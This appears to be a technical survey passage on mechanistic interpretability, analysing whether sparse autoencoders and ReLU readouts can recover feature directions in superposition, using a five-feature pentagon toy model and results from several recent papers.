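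Hierarchical features show both kinds of failure. Suppose a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is. If the two always occur in the same ratio, all the data lie on two rays, one for labradors and one for other dogs, and no method can recover the labrador direction from them. If the ratio varies, the data fill a wedge that extends towards the labrador direction, so they do contain information about it. But Dorrell proves that a dictionary that optimizes the objective cannot contain one atom that is active only when another is, unless the two coincide. It can instead have one atom for labradors and another for other dogs, a pattern known as feature absorption.

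This result follows from a condition that every locally optimal dictionary must satisfy. The condition uses each atom's strength after subtracting its mean and rescaling so that its minimum is −1. For each atom, the vector of its negated cosine similarities with all the atoms must lie in the convex hull of the rescaled strength vectors observed when that atom is inactive. If the labrador atom is always off when the dog atom is off, its rescaled strength is −1 in all of those observations, so the cosine similarity between the two atoms must be 1.

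Independent sparse features easily meet the condition. In the pentagon at p = 0.05, the rescaled strengths run from −1 to 39, but they only need to span −1 to 0.809. Dorrell tested an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found no violations among the 14 million pairs formed by its 3,700 most active features. Violations appeared when he applied it to other layers, to French and German text, or to code.

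The test is a useful check on training, but it cannot confirm that the directions are right. On pure samples from the pentagon, the reversed directions also satisfy the condition, even though their loss is higher.

### Zero error with the wrong directions

Real encoders are less capable than Dorrell's ideal one. A simple sparse autoencoder computes each strength as ReLU(v_i·h), with no bias, and rebuilds the activation from the same atoms v_i. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true directions are the unique optimum for this autoencoder when it has as many atoms as there are features and sparsity approaches its limit. Near that limit, almost every nonzero activation is a pure sample.

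The ReLU part of the theorem also assumes that no two directions form an acute angle. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this assumption, so this part covers only modest superposition and excludes even the pentagon.

Because of this violation, an encoder with the true directions also activates features 2 and 5 on a pure sample of feature 1, and the reconstruction is 1.191 times the correct length. Training can correct this by shrinking the atoms, which gives zero error on all five rays. The reversed pentagon can also reach zero error on these rays if its atoms are scaled down.

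| Atoms | Atom length | Atoms active on a pure sample | Error on pure samples | Total strength × atom length, at strength 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True directions | 0.916 | 3 | 0 | 1.358 |
| Reversed directions | 0.874 | 2 | 0 | 1.236 |

Here a sparsity penalty would favour the reversed directions under any measure of sparsity. Rare mixtures don't help identify the true directions either, because for features 1 and 2 at equal strength, the true directions overshoot by 10% and the reversed ones fall short by 9%. The encoder causes this failure, since the data are the same as before and determine the directions.

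A TopK encoder that keeps only the largest strength solves the problem. With the true directions, it activates only feature 1 and reproduces the sample exactly, whereas the reversed directions need two atoms to do so. If the encoder kept the two largest strengths, the true directions would again activate a neighbouring feature, at 0.309. Cui and colleagues prove a TopK version of their theorem for a suitable number of active atoms.

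They also argue that extreme sparsity is necessary, using a dedicated feature (1, 0) beside an opposite pair, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their printed example, in which the first two features are active, decodes correctly. When all three are active at strength 1, the pair cancels and the decoder fails to detect either feature in it. But this shows only that some strengths can't be recovered, and other inputs could still reveal the directions.

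In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a broader family of autoencoders, in which the encoder and decoder have separate weights. They approximate the loss by counting only inputs with one active feature. This approximate loss is zero whenever the autoencoder reproduces all of these inputs, and it can do this in many ways when it has more atoms than features. In a demonstration with four true directions, the loss was close to zero even though the learned directions matched none of them.

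The guarantee for the approximation is weak. It applies when each feature is active on at most 1/n of inputs, and at that limit the permitted error equals the largest squared error on any input. It becomes informative only when features are much rarer than this, so that most inputs have no active feature.

Training can also get stuck before it reaches zero loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two atoms, where one atom responds to both features and the other never becomes active. A solution with zero loss exists, but changing only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while the pattern of active atoms stays the same. They report that restarting inactive atoms lowered the final loss on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which fits this explanation.

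### Tests with known directions

With synthetic data, researchers can compare learned directions with true ones. Tang and colleagues generated activations from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active on 1% of inputs, and trained autoencoders with 16,000 atoms. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some encoder direction was above 0.95, ignoring sign.

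They also tested *feature anchoring*, which adds a penalty that pulls some atoms towards directions the researcher already knows. They excluded the anchored features from the scores.

| Autoencoder | Directions recovered | Mean best match | Recovered with anchoring | Mean best match with anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 | 0% | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 | 0% | 0.333 |
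| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 | 87.6% | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 | 89.4% | 0.988 |

JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero, and BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs. The ReLU result is barely better than chance, since 16,000 random directions would have a mean best match of about 0.15.

The large gap between methods on the same data is the clearest evidence in this literature that poor recovery is not always due to a limit of the data. The TopK result also shows that recovery does not require mostly pure samples. About ten features are active on an average input, and if they are independent, only one nonzero activation in 2,300 is pure. However, the benchmark has only 1.3 features per dimension, which makes it fairly easy in that respect.

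Cui and colleagues tested 200 features in 20 dimensions. Sparser features, a sparse activation function and more atoms each reduced the average number of features that activated an atom. These reductions support their theory qualitatively, but the average does not measure how close the atoms were to the true directions.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask instead whether two training runs on the same data agree. They prove that two runs must have nearly the same atoms and strengths if both reconstruct accurately, the active features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the atoms are well conditioned. The last condition applies to the combined set of atoms used by any two inputs. Whatever strengths these atoms are given, the squared length of their weighted sum must be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of the squared strengths.

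In the pentagon with one active feature at a time, two inputs together involve at most two directions, and δ is 0.809. With two active features at a time, two inputs can involve four directions. Four directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so δ is at least 1 and the condition no longer rules out different strengths giving the same activation.

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK autoencoder. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. A penalty then improves the conditioning, and finally a five-step encoder replaces the usual single-step one. The table shows the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs, again ignoring sign, for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

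| Autoencoder | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder almost eliminates the error and the disagreement, so the simple encoder was the main obstacle. The comparison with plain TopK is less fair because the synthetic strengths can be negative. A nonnegative method would need a separate atom for each direction of every feature, which is twice as many atoms as it had. For features with nonnegative strengths, allowing negative strengths also discards the information that determines the sign of the feature's direction.

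### Activations from trained networks

The pattern reverses on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, where the five-step encoder has the lowest error but the worst agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues found the same on the vision model DINOv2 and attribute the remaining disagreement to optimisation. That is plausible, but their results do not rule out that the data itself limits agreement. The synthetic activations are sums of a few fixed directions from a list of 4,096. If the real activations do not have this structure, there may be no single set of atoms for training to find.

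Agreement between runs is in any case only a minimum requirement, since two runs that agree may share the same mistake.

Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted autoencoder as a remedy when the data are not extremely sparse. It multiplies the reconstruction error in each dimension of the activation by a weight, which is larger for dimensions that seem to carry fewer features. They show that this can narrow the gap between reconstructing the activations and reconstructing the features. One term in the gap is guaranteed to vanish only if WᵀΓ²W is the n × n identity, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of weights. No weights can achieve this in superposition, where n > d, because WᵀΓ²W has rank at most d and the identity has rank n.

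On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the average auto-interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points, from about 76% to 80%, with gains in all 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict an atom's activity from a written summary of the inputs that activate it most. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a version of Cui and colleagues' work presented in 2026, emphasizes the failures more. Unless the features are extremely sparse, standard autoencoders shrink some of them and lose others completely.

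Higher interpretability scores do not show that the directions are right. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several interpretability evaluations.

Feature anchoring has a similar problem outside synthetic data, because nobody knows the true directions to anchor to. For the image model CLIP, Tang and colleagues instead used the average activation of each of 30 image classes. With these anchors, the mean best match between a TopK autoencoder's directions and the class averages rose from 0.517 to 0.851. Part of that gain may come from what all images have in common. Every class average contains it, so a direction anchored to one class will partly match the others.

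## How does a ReLU readout decode the pentagon?

The toy network estimates the strength of each feature as ReLU(w_i·h + b_i). This readout recovers the strengths fairly well even though the pentagon surrounds the origin. It does not invert h = Wx, which is impossible because many sets of strengths x give the same activation h.

### Many explanations for every activation

A list of nonnegative strengths x is an explanation of h if Wx = h. The theorem of Wang and colleagues implies that no activation has a unique explanation if the origin lies in the hull of the directions. In that case some nonzero λ ≥ 0 satisfies Wλ = 0, and adding λ to any explanation gives another.

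For the pentagon, λ can be 0.2 for every feature. Features 2 and 5 together can also produce the same activation as feature 1, since w_1 = 1.618 (w_2 + w_5). The five strengths must satisfy only two equations, one per coordinate, which leaves three degrees of freedom.

If no strength can exceed 1, an activation has only one explanation when it lies on the boundary of the set of possible activations, the decagon of radius 1.618. Any activation inside the decagon has an explanation in which all five strengths lie strictly between 0 and 1. Adding a small multiple of λ keeps them in that range, so there are infinitely many explanations.

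No number of dimensions solves the problem if the directions surround the origin, but one-sided directions can avoid it. In the lifted pentagon, which has the total strength as a third coordinate, a pure sample lies on an extreme ray and has only one explanation. Wang and colleagues show that, for n > d, d must be at least 2k + 1 for every input with at most k active features to have only one explanation. *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate* (Zarucha and Jung, 2024) constructs matrices that achieve this with exactly 2k + 1 dimensions.

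### How sparsity restores uniqueness

A decoder can still recover the strengths if it considers only sparse explanations. Zarucha and Jung give a general criterion. Let C be the set of strength vectors that can occur, and let F be the set of candidates the decoder considers, where F contains C. Choosing the candidate that best fits the activation recovers every x in C if and only if Wz ≠ Wx for every x in C and every other z in F.

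Suppose C and F both contain the nonnegative vectors with at most k active features. A difference of two such vectors has at most k positive and at most k negative entries, and every vector with at most k of each is such a difference. So k-sparse explanations are unique if and only if every nonzero v with Wv = 0 has more than k positive entries or more than k negative ones.

Three directions 120° apart pass this test for k = 2, because the only solutions of Wv = 0 are multiples of (1, 1, 1), which have three entries of the same sign. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same activation. If at most two primaries may be active, only the dark red is possible. Under that limit, the model cannot represent salmon or white, both of which need all three.

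The same argument applies to any d + 1 directions that surround the origin in d dimensions. Any two explanations of the same activation differ by a multiple of a strictly positive vector, so at most one of them can have a feature at zero. Up to d features can therefore be active together without ambiguity.

The pentagon has five directions, two more than are needed to surround the origin in a plane. Because of the extra directions, two active features can produce the same activation as a third feature alone, so the features can be decoded uniquely only when at most one is active.

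Every activation that lies off the five feature rays can come from three different pairs of active features. For example, the activation produced by features 1 and 2 at strength 0.3 each could also come from feature 2 at 0.785 and feature 5 at 0.485, or from feature 1 at 0.785 and feature 3 at 0.485. All these strengths are below 1, so the toy model's distribution permits all three pairs.

When the sparse explanation is unique, a small amount of noise causes only a limited error. Zarucha and Jung prove that, under conditions like these, the best-fitting candidate has an error of at most 2/τ times the length of the noise, where τ is the smallest ratio of ‖W(z − x)‖ to ‖z − x‖. This bound is 2.41 times the length of the noise for the pentagon with one active feature and 2.83 times for the triangle with two.

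### Five thresholds on the pentagon

The ReLU readout computes each feature separately, with one inner product and one threshold, rather than searching for a set of features that explains the activation. Setting every bias to −0.309 cancels the interference that a feature at full strength causes in its neighbours. On the unit pentagon, the readout then works as follows.

| Active features | Inner products w_i·h, features 1 to 5 | Readings, features 1 to 5 |
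| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 at strength 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 at strength 0.3 | 0.3, 0.093, −0.243, −0.243, 0.093 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 at strength 1 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5, 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 1.618, 0.5, −1.309, −1.309, 0.5 | 1.309, 0.191, 0, 0, 0.191 |
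| All five at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When a single feature is active, only its own reading is positive, but the bias lowers that reading by 0.309. The reading is therefore zero when the feature's strength is below 0.309.

Two neighbours at full strength have exact readings, because each adds 0.309 to the other and the bias takes it away again. More generally, if features 1 and 2 have strengths a and b, their readings are

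a − 0.309(1 − b) and b − 0.309(1 − a),

or zero where these are negative. The other three readings are zero for any a and b up to 1. A neighbouring pair therefore never makes an absent feature appear, although a weak member of the pair may be lost.

The error is worse when two features that are not neighbours are active together. Features 1 and 3, for example, partly cancel, so w_1 + w_3 = 0.618 w_2. When both are at full strength, the readout is zero for each of them and positive for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. If features 1 and 3 have strengths a and c, the reading for feature 2 is 0.309(a + c − 1) whenever a + c exceeds 1.

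No other readout could fix the case of equal strengths without decoding a different input wrongly, because features 1 and 3 at strength 1 give exactly the same activation as feature 2 at strength 0.618. In sparse data, a single active feature is the better guess.

When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, about 1.1% of inputs have exactly two active features that are not neighbours. In half of these cases, the two features' strengths sum to more than 1, so this kind of false reading affects about one input in 190.

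### What the bias does geometrically

Feature 1's reading is positive where w_1·h > −b_1. With zero bias, this region is a half-plane whose boundary passes through the origin. It contains w_1, w_2 and w_5, so feature 1 at strength 1 gives the readings (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309).

Choosing a different half-plane through the origin would not isolate feature 1, because the feature directions are 72° apart and an open half-plane spans 180°, so it always contains at least two of them. A negative bias moves the boundary away from the origin. At a bias of −0.309, the boundary is the vertical line through w_2 and w_5, which cuts the vertex w_1 off the hull and leaves it as the only feature direction on the far side.

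The boundaries of the five features are the pentagon's five diagonals, which form a five-pointed star. Activations in the small pentagon at the centre of the star have no positive readings. Exactly one reading is positive in each point of the star. Two are positive in each gap between neighbouring points, next to a side of the large pentagon. The sum of w_1 and w_3 falls in the star's point for feature 2.

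When no feature is active, the dead zone at the centre also removes any noise shorter than 0.309, so all five readings stay at zero. For any input, noise changes the list of readings by at most √2.5 ≈ 1.58 times its own length, because Wᵀ stretches every vector in the plane by that factor and ReLU never magnifies a change.

This construction depends on the vertices of the hull, so it can work even though the cone has no edges. Any two different unit vectors have an inner product below 1, so a line perpendicular to w_i can separate w_i from any finite number of other unit vectors, whether or not the directions surround the origin. However, the threshold has to rise as the directions get closer together. With n evenly spaced directions in the plane, it is cos(360°/n), which is 0.5 for six features, 0.809 for ten and 0.998 for a hundred, where the readout would miss any feature weaker than 0.998.

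### The bias that training prefers

A bias of −0.309 makes the arithmetic simple, but the trained network achieves a lower loss by also changing the lengths of its directions. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. When no features are active, the loss penalises only positive biases. Among the other inputs, those with exactly one active feature matter most when features are rare.

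Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived a closed formula for the loss on such inputs, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose all five directions have squared length s and all five biases are −β, with β between 0 and 0.309s. The squared error, summed over the five outputs and averaged over inputs, is then one third of

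2(0.309s − β)³/(0.309s) + (1 − s)² + 3(1 − s)β + 3β² − β³(1/s + 1/s²).

The first term is the false readings of the two neighbours. The rest is the error in the active feature's own reading.

| Length of each direction | Bias | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.076 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.028 |
| 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.016 |

At unit length, removing all the interference is slightly worse than removing none, because too much strength is lost. The best bias at that length is −0.125, which leaves some interference. Longer directions can compensate for the bias, and the last row gives the length and bias that minimise the formula.

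At that optimum, feature 1 at full strength has a reading of 1.09, and each neighbour has a false reading of 0.14. These false readings appear only when feature 1 is stronger than 0.67. In return, the strength below which the readout loses features falls from 0.309 to 0.21.

Chen and colleagues prove that a pentagon of this kind is a critical point of the loss, meaning that small changes to the weights and biases do not alter the loss to first order. They also calculate that, with six features, a pentagon that ignores the sixth has a loss of 0.069, of which 0.056 comes from the ignored feature. A hexagon stores all six features and has a lower loss of 0.048, although its error per feature is about three times the pentagon's error on each of the five features the pentagon stores.

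A linear readout would perform far worse than any of these ReLU readouts with well-chosen biases. Shi and colleagues show that for two opposite features on a line, the best linear decoder explains half of the variance in each feature's strength, however rare the features are. For the pentagon, the rank bound they use limits a linear decoder to 2/5 of the total variance, because a linear map from two dimensions can capture at most two of five equally variable, uncorrelated strengths. With the optimal length and bias, the ReLU readout approaches 95% of the variance as features become rarer. For the triangle it approaches 100%, because a single active feature causes only negative interference and the readout needs no bias.

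### Minimising the total strength

A more powerful decoder can search for the explanation with the smallest total strength:

minimise x_1 + … + x_n, subject to Wx = h and x ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it efficiently. Finding the explanation with the fewest active features is NP-hard in general, so signal-processing researchers solve the linear program instead.

For the pentagon, the solution has at most two active features, and if it has two, they are neighbours. If features 1 and 3 were both active, replacing the same small amount of each with 0.618 times that amount of feature 2 would give the same activation with a smaller total. The same argument rules out every other pair of features that are not neighbours, and any three of the five features include such a pair.

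This decoder exactly recovers every feature that is active alone and every pair of neighbouring features, at any strength. Like the ReLU readout, it fails on pairs that are not neighbours. For features 1 and 3 at strength 1, it returns feature 2 at 0.618. If feature 1 has strength a and feature 3 has a smaller strength c, it returns feature 1 at a − c and feature 2 at 0.618c.

*Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ₁-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) describes Donoho and Tanner's geometric condition for this decoder to recover every input with at most k active features. Every set of k nonzero vertices of the convex hull of the directions and the origin must span a face of that hull. The pentagon meets this condition for k = 1 because each vertex is a face. It fails for k = 2 because two non-neighbouring vertices span a diagonal, which is not a side. The triangle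 meets the condition for k = 2 because every two vertices span a side.

The linear program, which minimizes total strength, can do worse than the ReLU readout. Features 5, 1 and 2 at strength 1 add up to 1.618 w_1, and the linear program returns feature 1 alone at strength 1.618. The ReLU readout returns all three active features, though with inaccurate strengths. Adding the constraint that no strength exceeds 1 would correct the linear program here, because 1.618 w_1 is a vertex of the decagon and only one set of strengths between 0 and 1 produces it.

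### An exact condition for detecting active features

Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask only whether the ReLU readout gives the right set of active features. They assume that every strength is 0 or 1, since a readout with a negative bias can always miss a weak enough feature. Let k(W) be the largest k for which some choice of biases gives the right set for every input with at most k active features.

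For feature i, let P_k be the sum of the k largest values of the positive part of w_i·w_j over the other features j. Let N_(k−1) be the sum of the k − 1 largest sizes of the negative inner products, again counting zero where an inner product is positive. Their Lemma 4 states that k(W) is at least k if and only if

P_k + N_(k−1) < ‖w_i‖² for every feature i.

The proof compares the two mistakes that the readout can make about feature i.

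1. Suppose feature i is absent and up to k others are active. Its reading must be zero, so the interference must not exceed −b_i. The largest possible interference is P_k, so this requires P_k ≤ −b_i.
2. Suppose feature i is active with up to k − 1 others. Its reading must be positive, so ‖w_i‖² plus the interference must exceed −b_i. The most negative interference is −N_(k−1), so this requires −b_i < ‖w_i‖² − N_(k−1).

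A bias that satisfies both requirements exists exactly when P_k is less than ‖w_i‖² − N_(k−1). Each feature has its own bias, so the biases can be chosen independently.

With one active feature, the pentagon meets the condition because 0.309 < 1, and any bias from −0.309 down to just above −1 works. With two, the condition fails because P_2 is 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618 and N_1 is 0.809, which add up to 1.427. For example, w_1·h is 0.618 when features 2 and 5 are active and feature 1 is absent, but only 0.191 when features 1 and 3 are active, so any threshold low enough to detect feature 1 in the second case would also falsely detect it in the first.

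The triangle has no positive inner products, so P_2 is zero, and N_1 is 0.5. The guarantee therefore covers two active features, even with zero bias. With three, N_2 reaches 1 and the condition fails. The guarantee concerns only which features are active, not their strengths. Two triangle features at strength 1 both have readings of 0.5. If their strengths were 1 and 0.4, the weaker one would be lost.

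For strengths of 0 or 1, the pentagon's limit comes from the readout, not from W. The 32 possible inputs give 31 different activations, because only the empty input and the input with all five features share one. A decoder with a table of these activations could identify every other input. Ambiguities such as w_1 = 1.618(w_2 + w_5) do not arise here because they involve strengths other than 0 and 1.

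### Readouts in high dimensions

Interference in a high-dimensional space comes from many small overlaps, which can add up or cancel. A guarantee for every possible set of active features has to cover the case where they add up.

An equiangular tight frame shows the effect clearly because all its inner products have the same size μ. Suppose there are more than d + 1 directions. In the worst case, k active features all have positive overlaps with an absent feature, and k − 1 have negative overlaps with a present one. Lemma 4 then requires (2k − 1)μ < 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that at least one feature has enough overlaps of both signs for this worst case to occur, so the limit is exact. When n is much larger than d, μ is close to 1/√d, and the limit is about √d/2. That is about 16 active features in 1,000 dimensions. (Equiangular frames exist only for some combinations of n and d.)

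For n feature directions with random Gaussian entries in d dimensions, the guarantee covers on the order of √(d/log n) active features. Its constants are conservative, so with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it covers only one active feature.

If the active features are random instead, most of the overlaps cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume that each feature is independently active with probability p, and use the biases

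b_i = −½‖w_i‖² − p × (the sum of w_i·w_j over the other features j).

The first term places the threshold halfway between the readings for an absent and a present feature. The second subtracts the average interference. For a tight frame of unit vectors with small overlaps, a readout with these biases detects exactly the right features with high probability as long as the average number of active features is well below d/log n. If the directions also sum to zero, as they do in many sets that surround the origin, all the biases are equal.

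A rough calculation explains the difference between √d and d/log n. With k random features active, the interference in another feature's reading has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). Decoding only requires the interference to stay below the threshold of one half for all n features at once. If the interference is approximately normally distributed, this is likely when k is a small enough multiple of d/log n.

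With 10,000 random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions and 20 active features, the readings of absent features have a standard deviation of 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore 3.5 standard deviations from zero, but with almost 10,000 absent features, it still gives about two false readings per input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces this to about one per nine inputs, while the readout misses an active feature on about one input in 27. The stronger negative bias reduces total errors because absent features far outnumber active ones.

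The theorem gives no guarantee in this example because, for 10,000 features and 90% confidence, it requires every overlap to be below 0.061, and the largest overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions is about 0.18. The approximate calculation is a better guide to how the readout would behave at this size.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an example where decoding works beyond the worst-case limit. Their 50 directions in 25 dimensions form an equiangular tight frame and sum to zero, so they surround the origin. Every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7, which guarantees correct decoding for three active features. Their example has six, and a threshold of 6/7 still picks out exactly those six. No inactive feature passes, because six overlaps can sum to at most 6/7. Each active feature passes because at least three of its five overlaps with the others happen to be positive. Multiplying the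 readings by 7/3 then brings them closer to 1.

Searching for the smallest total strength can do much better than thresholds in the worst case. Shi and colleagues compare decoders by the number of dimensions each needs to recover every input with k active features. For suitable directions, this kind of sparse optimisation needs a number proportional to k log(n/k). A single linear map that approximates all the strengths needs nearly k², which matches the √d limit for thresholds on an equiangular frame. The pentagon doesn't show this advantage, because neither decoder can guarantee recovery of more than one active feature there.

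### What the readout has that vertex finding lacks

The ReLU readout and vertex finding have trouble with different mixtures. When two features are active, neighbouring pairs can lie outside the pentagon and replace its vertices as corners of the hull. The readout decodes these pairs exactly when both features are at full strength. Pairs that are not neighbours cause the readout's worst errors, but they never leave the pentagon. If features 1 and 3 have strengths a ≥ c, their activation aw_1 + cw_3 equals (a − c)w_1 + 0.618c w_2, and these coefficients sum to at most 1.

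Vertex finding has to infer the directions from activations alone, whereas the toy network learns its directions and readout together, with the true strengths as training targets. If the network's readout used the reversed directions −w_1, …, −w_5 instead, with biases of −0.309, feature 1 at strength 1 would give readings of 0.5 for features 3 and 4 and 0 for feature 1. The squared error would be 1.5, compared with 0.095 for the correct directions, so training would quickly eliminate this readout. Without the strengths, the reversed pentagon can explain the activation data well.

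The encoder and readout share the same W, so the outputs depend on W only through WᵀW. Rotating all five directions together therefore leaves the loss unchanged, as Chen and colleagues note, and training can produce a pentagon in any orientation. Someone who analyses the activations afterwards has to find out which orientation it produced.

The network also learns the scale of the strengths during training. A bias of −0.309 removes the interference from a single feature only because no strength exceeds 1. If feature 1 had strength 2, each of its neighbours would have a false reading of 0.309. With exponentially distributed strengths of mean 0.5, about 14% of active features would be stronger than 1, and no fixed bias could remove the interference from all of them. A cone contains no information about scale, so such a threshold cannot be derived from it.

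Rare errors also add little to the training objective, because it averages over all inputs. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the readout can misread every non-neighbouring pair and still do well, since only 1.1% of inputs have such a pair active and no other feature. A hull, by contrast, does not depend on how often inputs occur.

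## Can the directions be read off the readout itself?

Activation data record only h, but the network then computes ReLU(w_i·h + b_i), where w_i is row i of the output layer's matrix Wᵀ. Anyone with access to the toy network's weights can therefore read all five feature directions from that matrix, including their lengths and signs, without collecting any activations, even though the directions surround the origin.

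Larger networks also have weights to inspect, but nobody has labelled which parts belong to which feature. Several research groups are developing algorithms that split weights into parts automatically, and they test them on the toy model, where the right answer is known. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that the right parts are the separate columns of W, since the network uses column i only when feature i is active. Its method finds these columns with a small error. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same standard. The method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) split a network with five features and two dimensions into five parts, whose directions were almost parallel to the true ones. But it could not determine their signs, and the reconstruction error was 19%.

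### Five bending lines

Suppose the researcher cannot see the weights but can feed any activation h to the readout and observe the five outputs. For the unit pentagon with every bias at −0.309, output i is zero up to the line w_i·h = 0.309 and rises steadily beyond it. The output bends along that line, which is perpendicular to w_i.

To find w_1, she can move right from the origin until output 1 becomes positive, which happens at (0.309, 0). If she moves out at 36° instead, it happens at (0.309, 0.225). The line through these two points is vertical, and w_1 is perpendicular to it. Output 1 is positive to the right of the line, so w_1 points along (1, 0). The slope of output 1 in that direction gives the length of w_1. The output rises from 0.691 at (1, 0) to 0.791 at (1.1, 0), which is 1 per unit of distance, so w_1 has length 1.

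The five lines are the diagonals of the unit pentagon, and they enclose a central pentagon where every output is zero. Each side of the central pentagon faces a feature direction, and each corner, 0.382 from the origin, lies directly opposite one. For example, the corner at (0.309, 0.225) is opposite w_4. A researcher who mistook the corners for features would get every direction reversed.

Activation data alone do not show these lines, because the biases do not appear in h = Wx. Changing every bias from −0.309 to −0.125 moves the lines inwards but leaves every activation unchanged. A single query of the readout is also enough to tell W from −W, which is impossible from the activations alone when all five features are always active with uniform strengths. At h = (0.35, 0), the true readout gives 0.041 for feature 1, while a readout with the reversed directions and the same biases gives zero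 for every feature.

The researcher must be able to set h itself. If she can choose only the network's input x, she sees output 1 bend where the inner product of x with (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) equals 0.309. Those five numbers are the inner products of w_1 with the five feature directions. She learns the shape of the pentagon this way, but not how it is rotated or reflected in the hidden plane.

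Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used bends to recover the weights of networks with several ReLU layers. Their algorithm works through the first layer as follows:

1. Query the network along long random line segments, and narrow down the points where the slope of the output changes.
2. Fit a flat hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line, to the bends near each such point.
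3. Check whether the output also bends at distant points on the same hyperplane. If it does, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron, and its equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to scale and sign.

The bends of later neurons usually fail the third step, because they change direction where they cross the bends of earlier neurons. The size of each turn gives the weight between the two neurons. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. In principle, then, the normals can be recovered even from a deep readout, using the flat hyperplanes of the neurons that read h directly.

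### When only the sum of the outputs is visible

Now suppose the researcher can see only the sum of the pentagon's five outputs,

f(h) = ReLU(w_1·h − 0.309) + … + ReLU(w_5·h − 0.309).

The sum bends along the same five lines, so she can still find them, but she can no longer tell which way the normals point. For any number z, ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. The five inner products w_i·h sum to zero, so

f(h) = ReLU(−w_1·h + 0.309) + … + ReLU(−w_5·h + 0.309) − 1.545.

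This is a readout for the reversed pentagon, with positive biases and a constant subtracted. Both formulas give the same output for every query; at h = (1, 0), for instance, both give 0.691. So even with access to the readout, the researcher again cannot distinguish W from −W. She could if she knew that the biases were negative.

The same substitution works for any directions that surround the origin, provided the network adds the outputs with positive weights c_i that satisfy Wc = 0.

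### What the network reads and what each feature writes

With tied weights, the readout detects feature i using the same vector w_i that the feature adds to the activation h. Most networks use different weights for writing and reading. Output i is then ReLU(r_i·h + b_i), where r_i is the readout normal. Queries reveal r_i, which may not point in the same direction as w_i.

To see how far apart they can be, replace every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. The feature directions become Aw_i. To keep the outputs the same, each normal must become A⁻ᵀr_i, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, because

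(A⁻ᵀr_i)·(Ah) = r_i·h.

In a simple example with two features, the first has (1, 0) as both its direction and its normal, the second has (0, 1) as both, and A skews the plane by sending (h_1, h_2) to (h_1 + h_2, h_2).

| Feature | Direction it writes | Readout normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Feature 1's normal is now 45° away from its direction. The normal has to be perpendicular to feature 2's direction, (1, 1), since otherwise feature 2 would interfere with the reading of feature 1. A feature's normal therefore depends on the other features' directions as well as its own.

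Confusing a feature's direction with its normal matters when a researcher wants to steer the network by adding a feature to the activation. Adding the direction (1, 0) raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and does not change the reading of feature 2. Adding the normal (1, −1) raises the reading of feature 1 by 2 and lowers that of feature 2 by 1.

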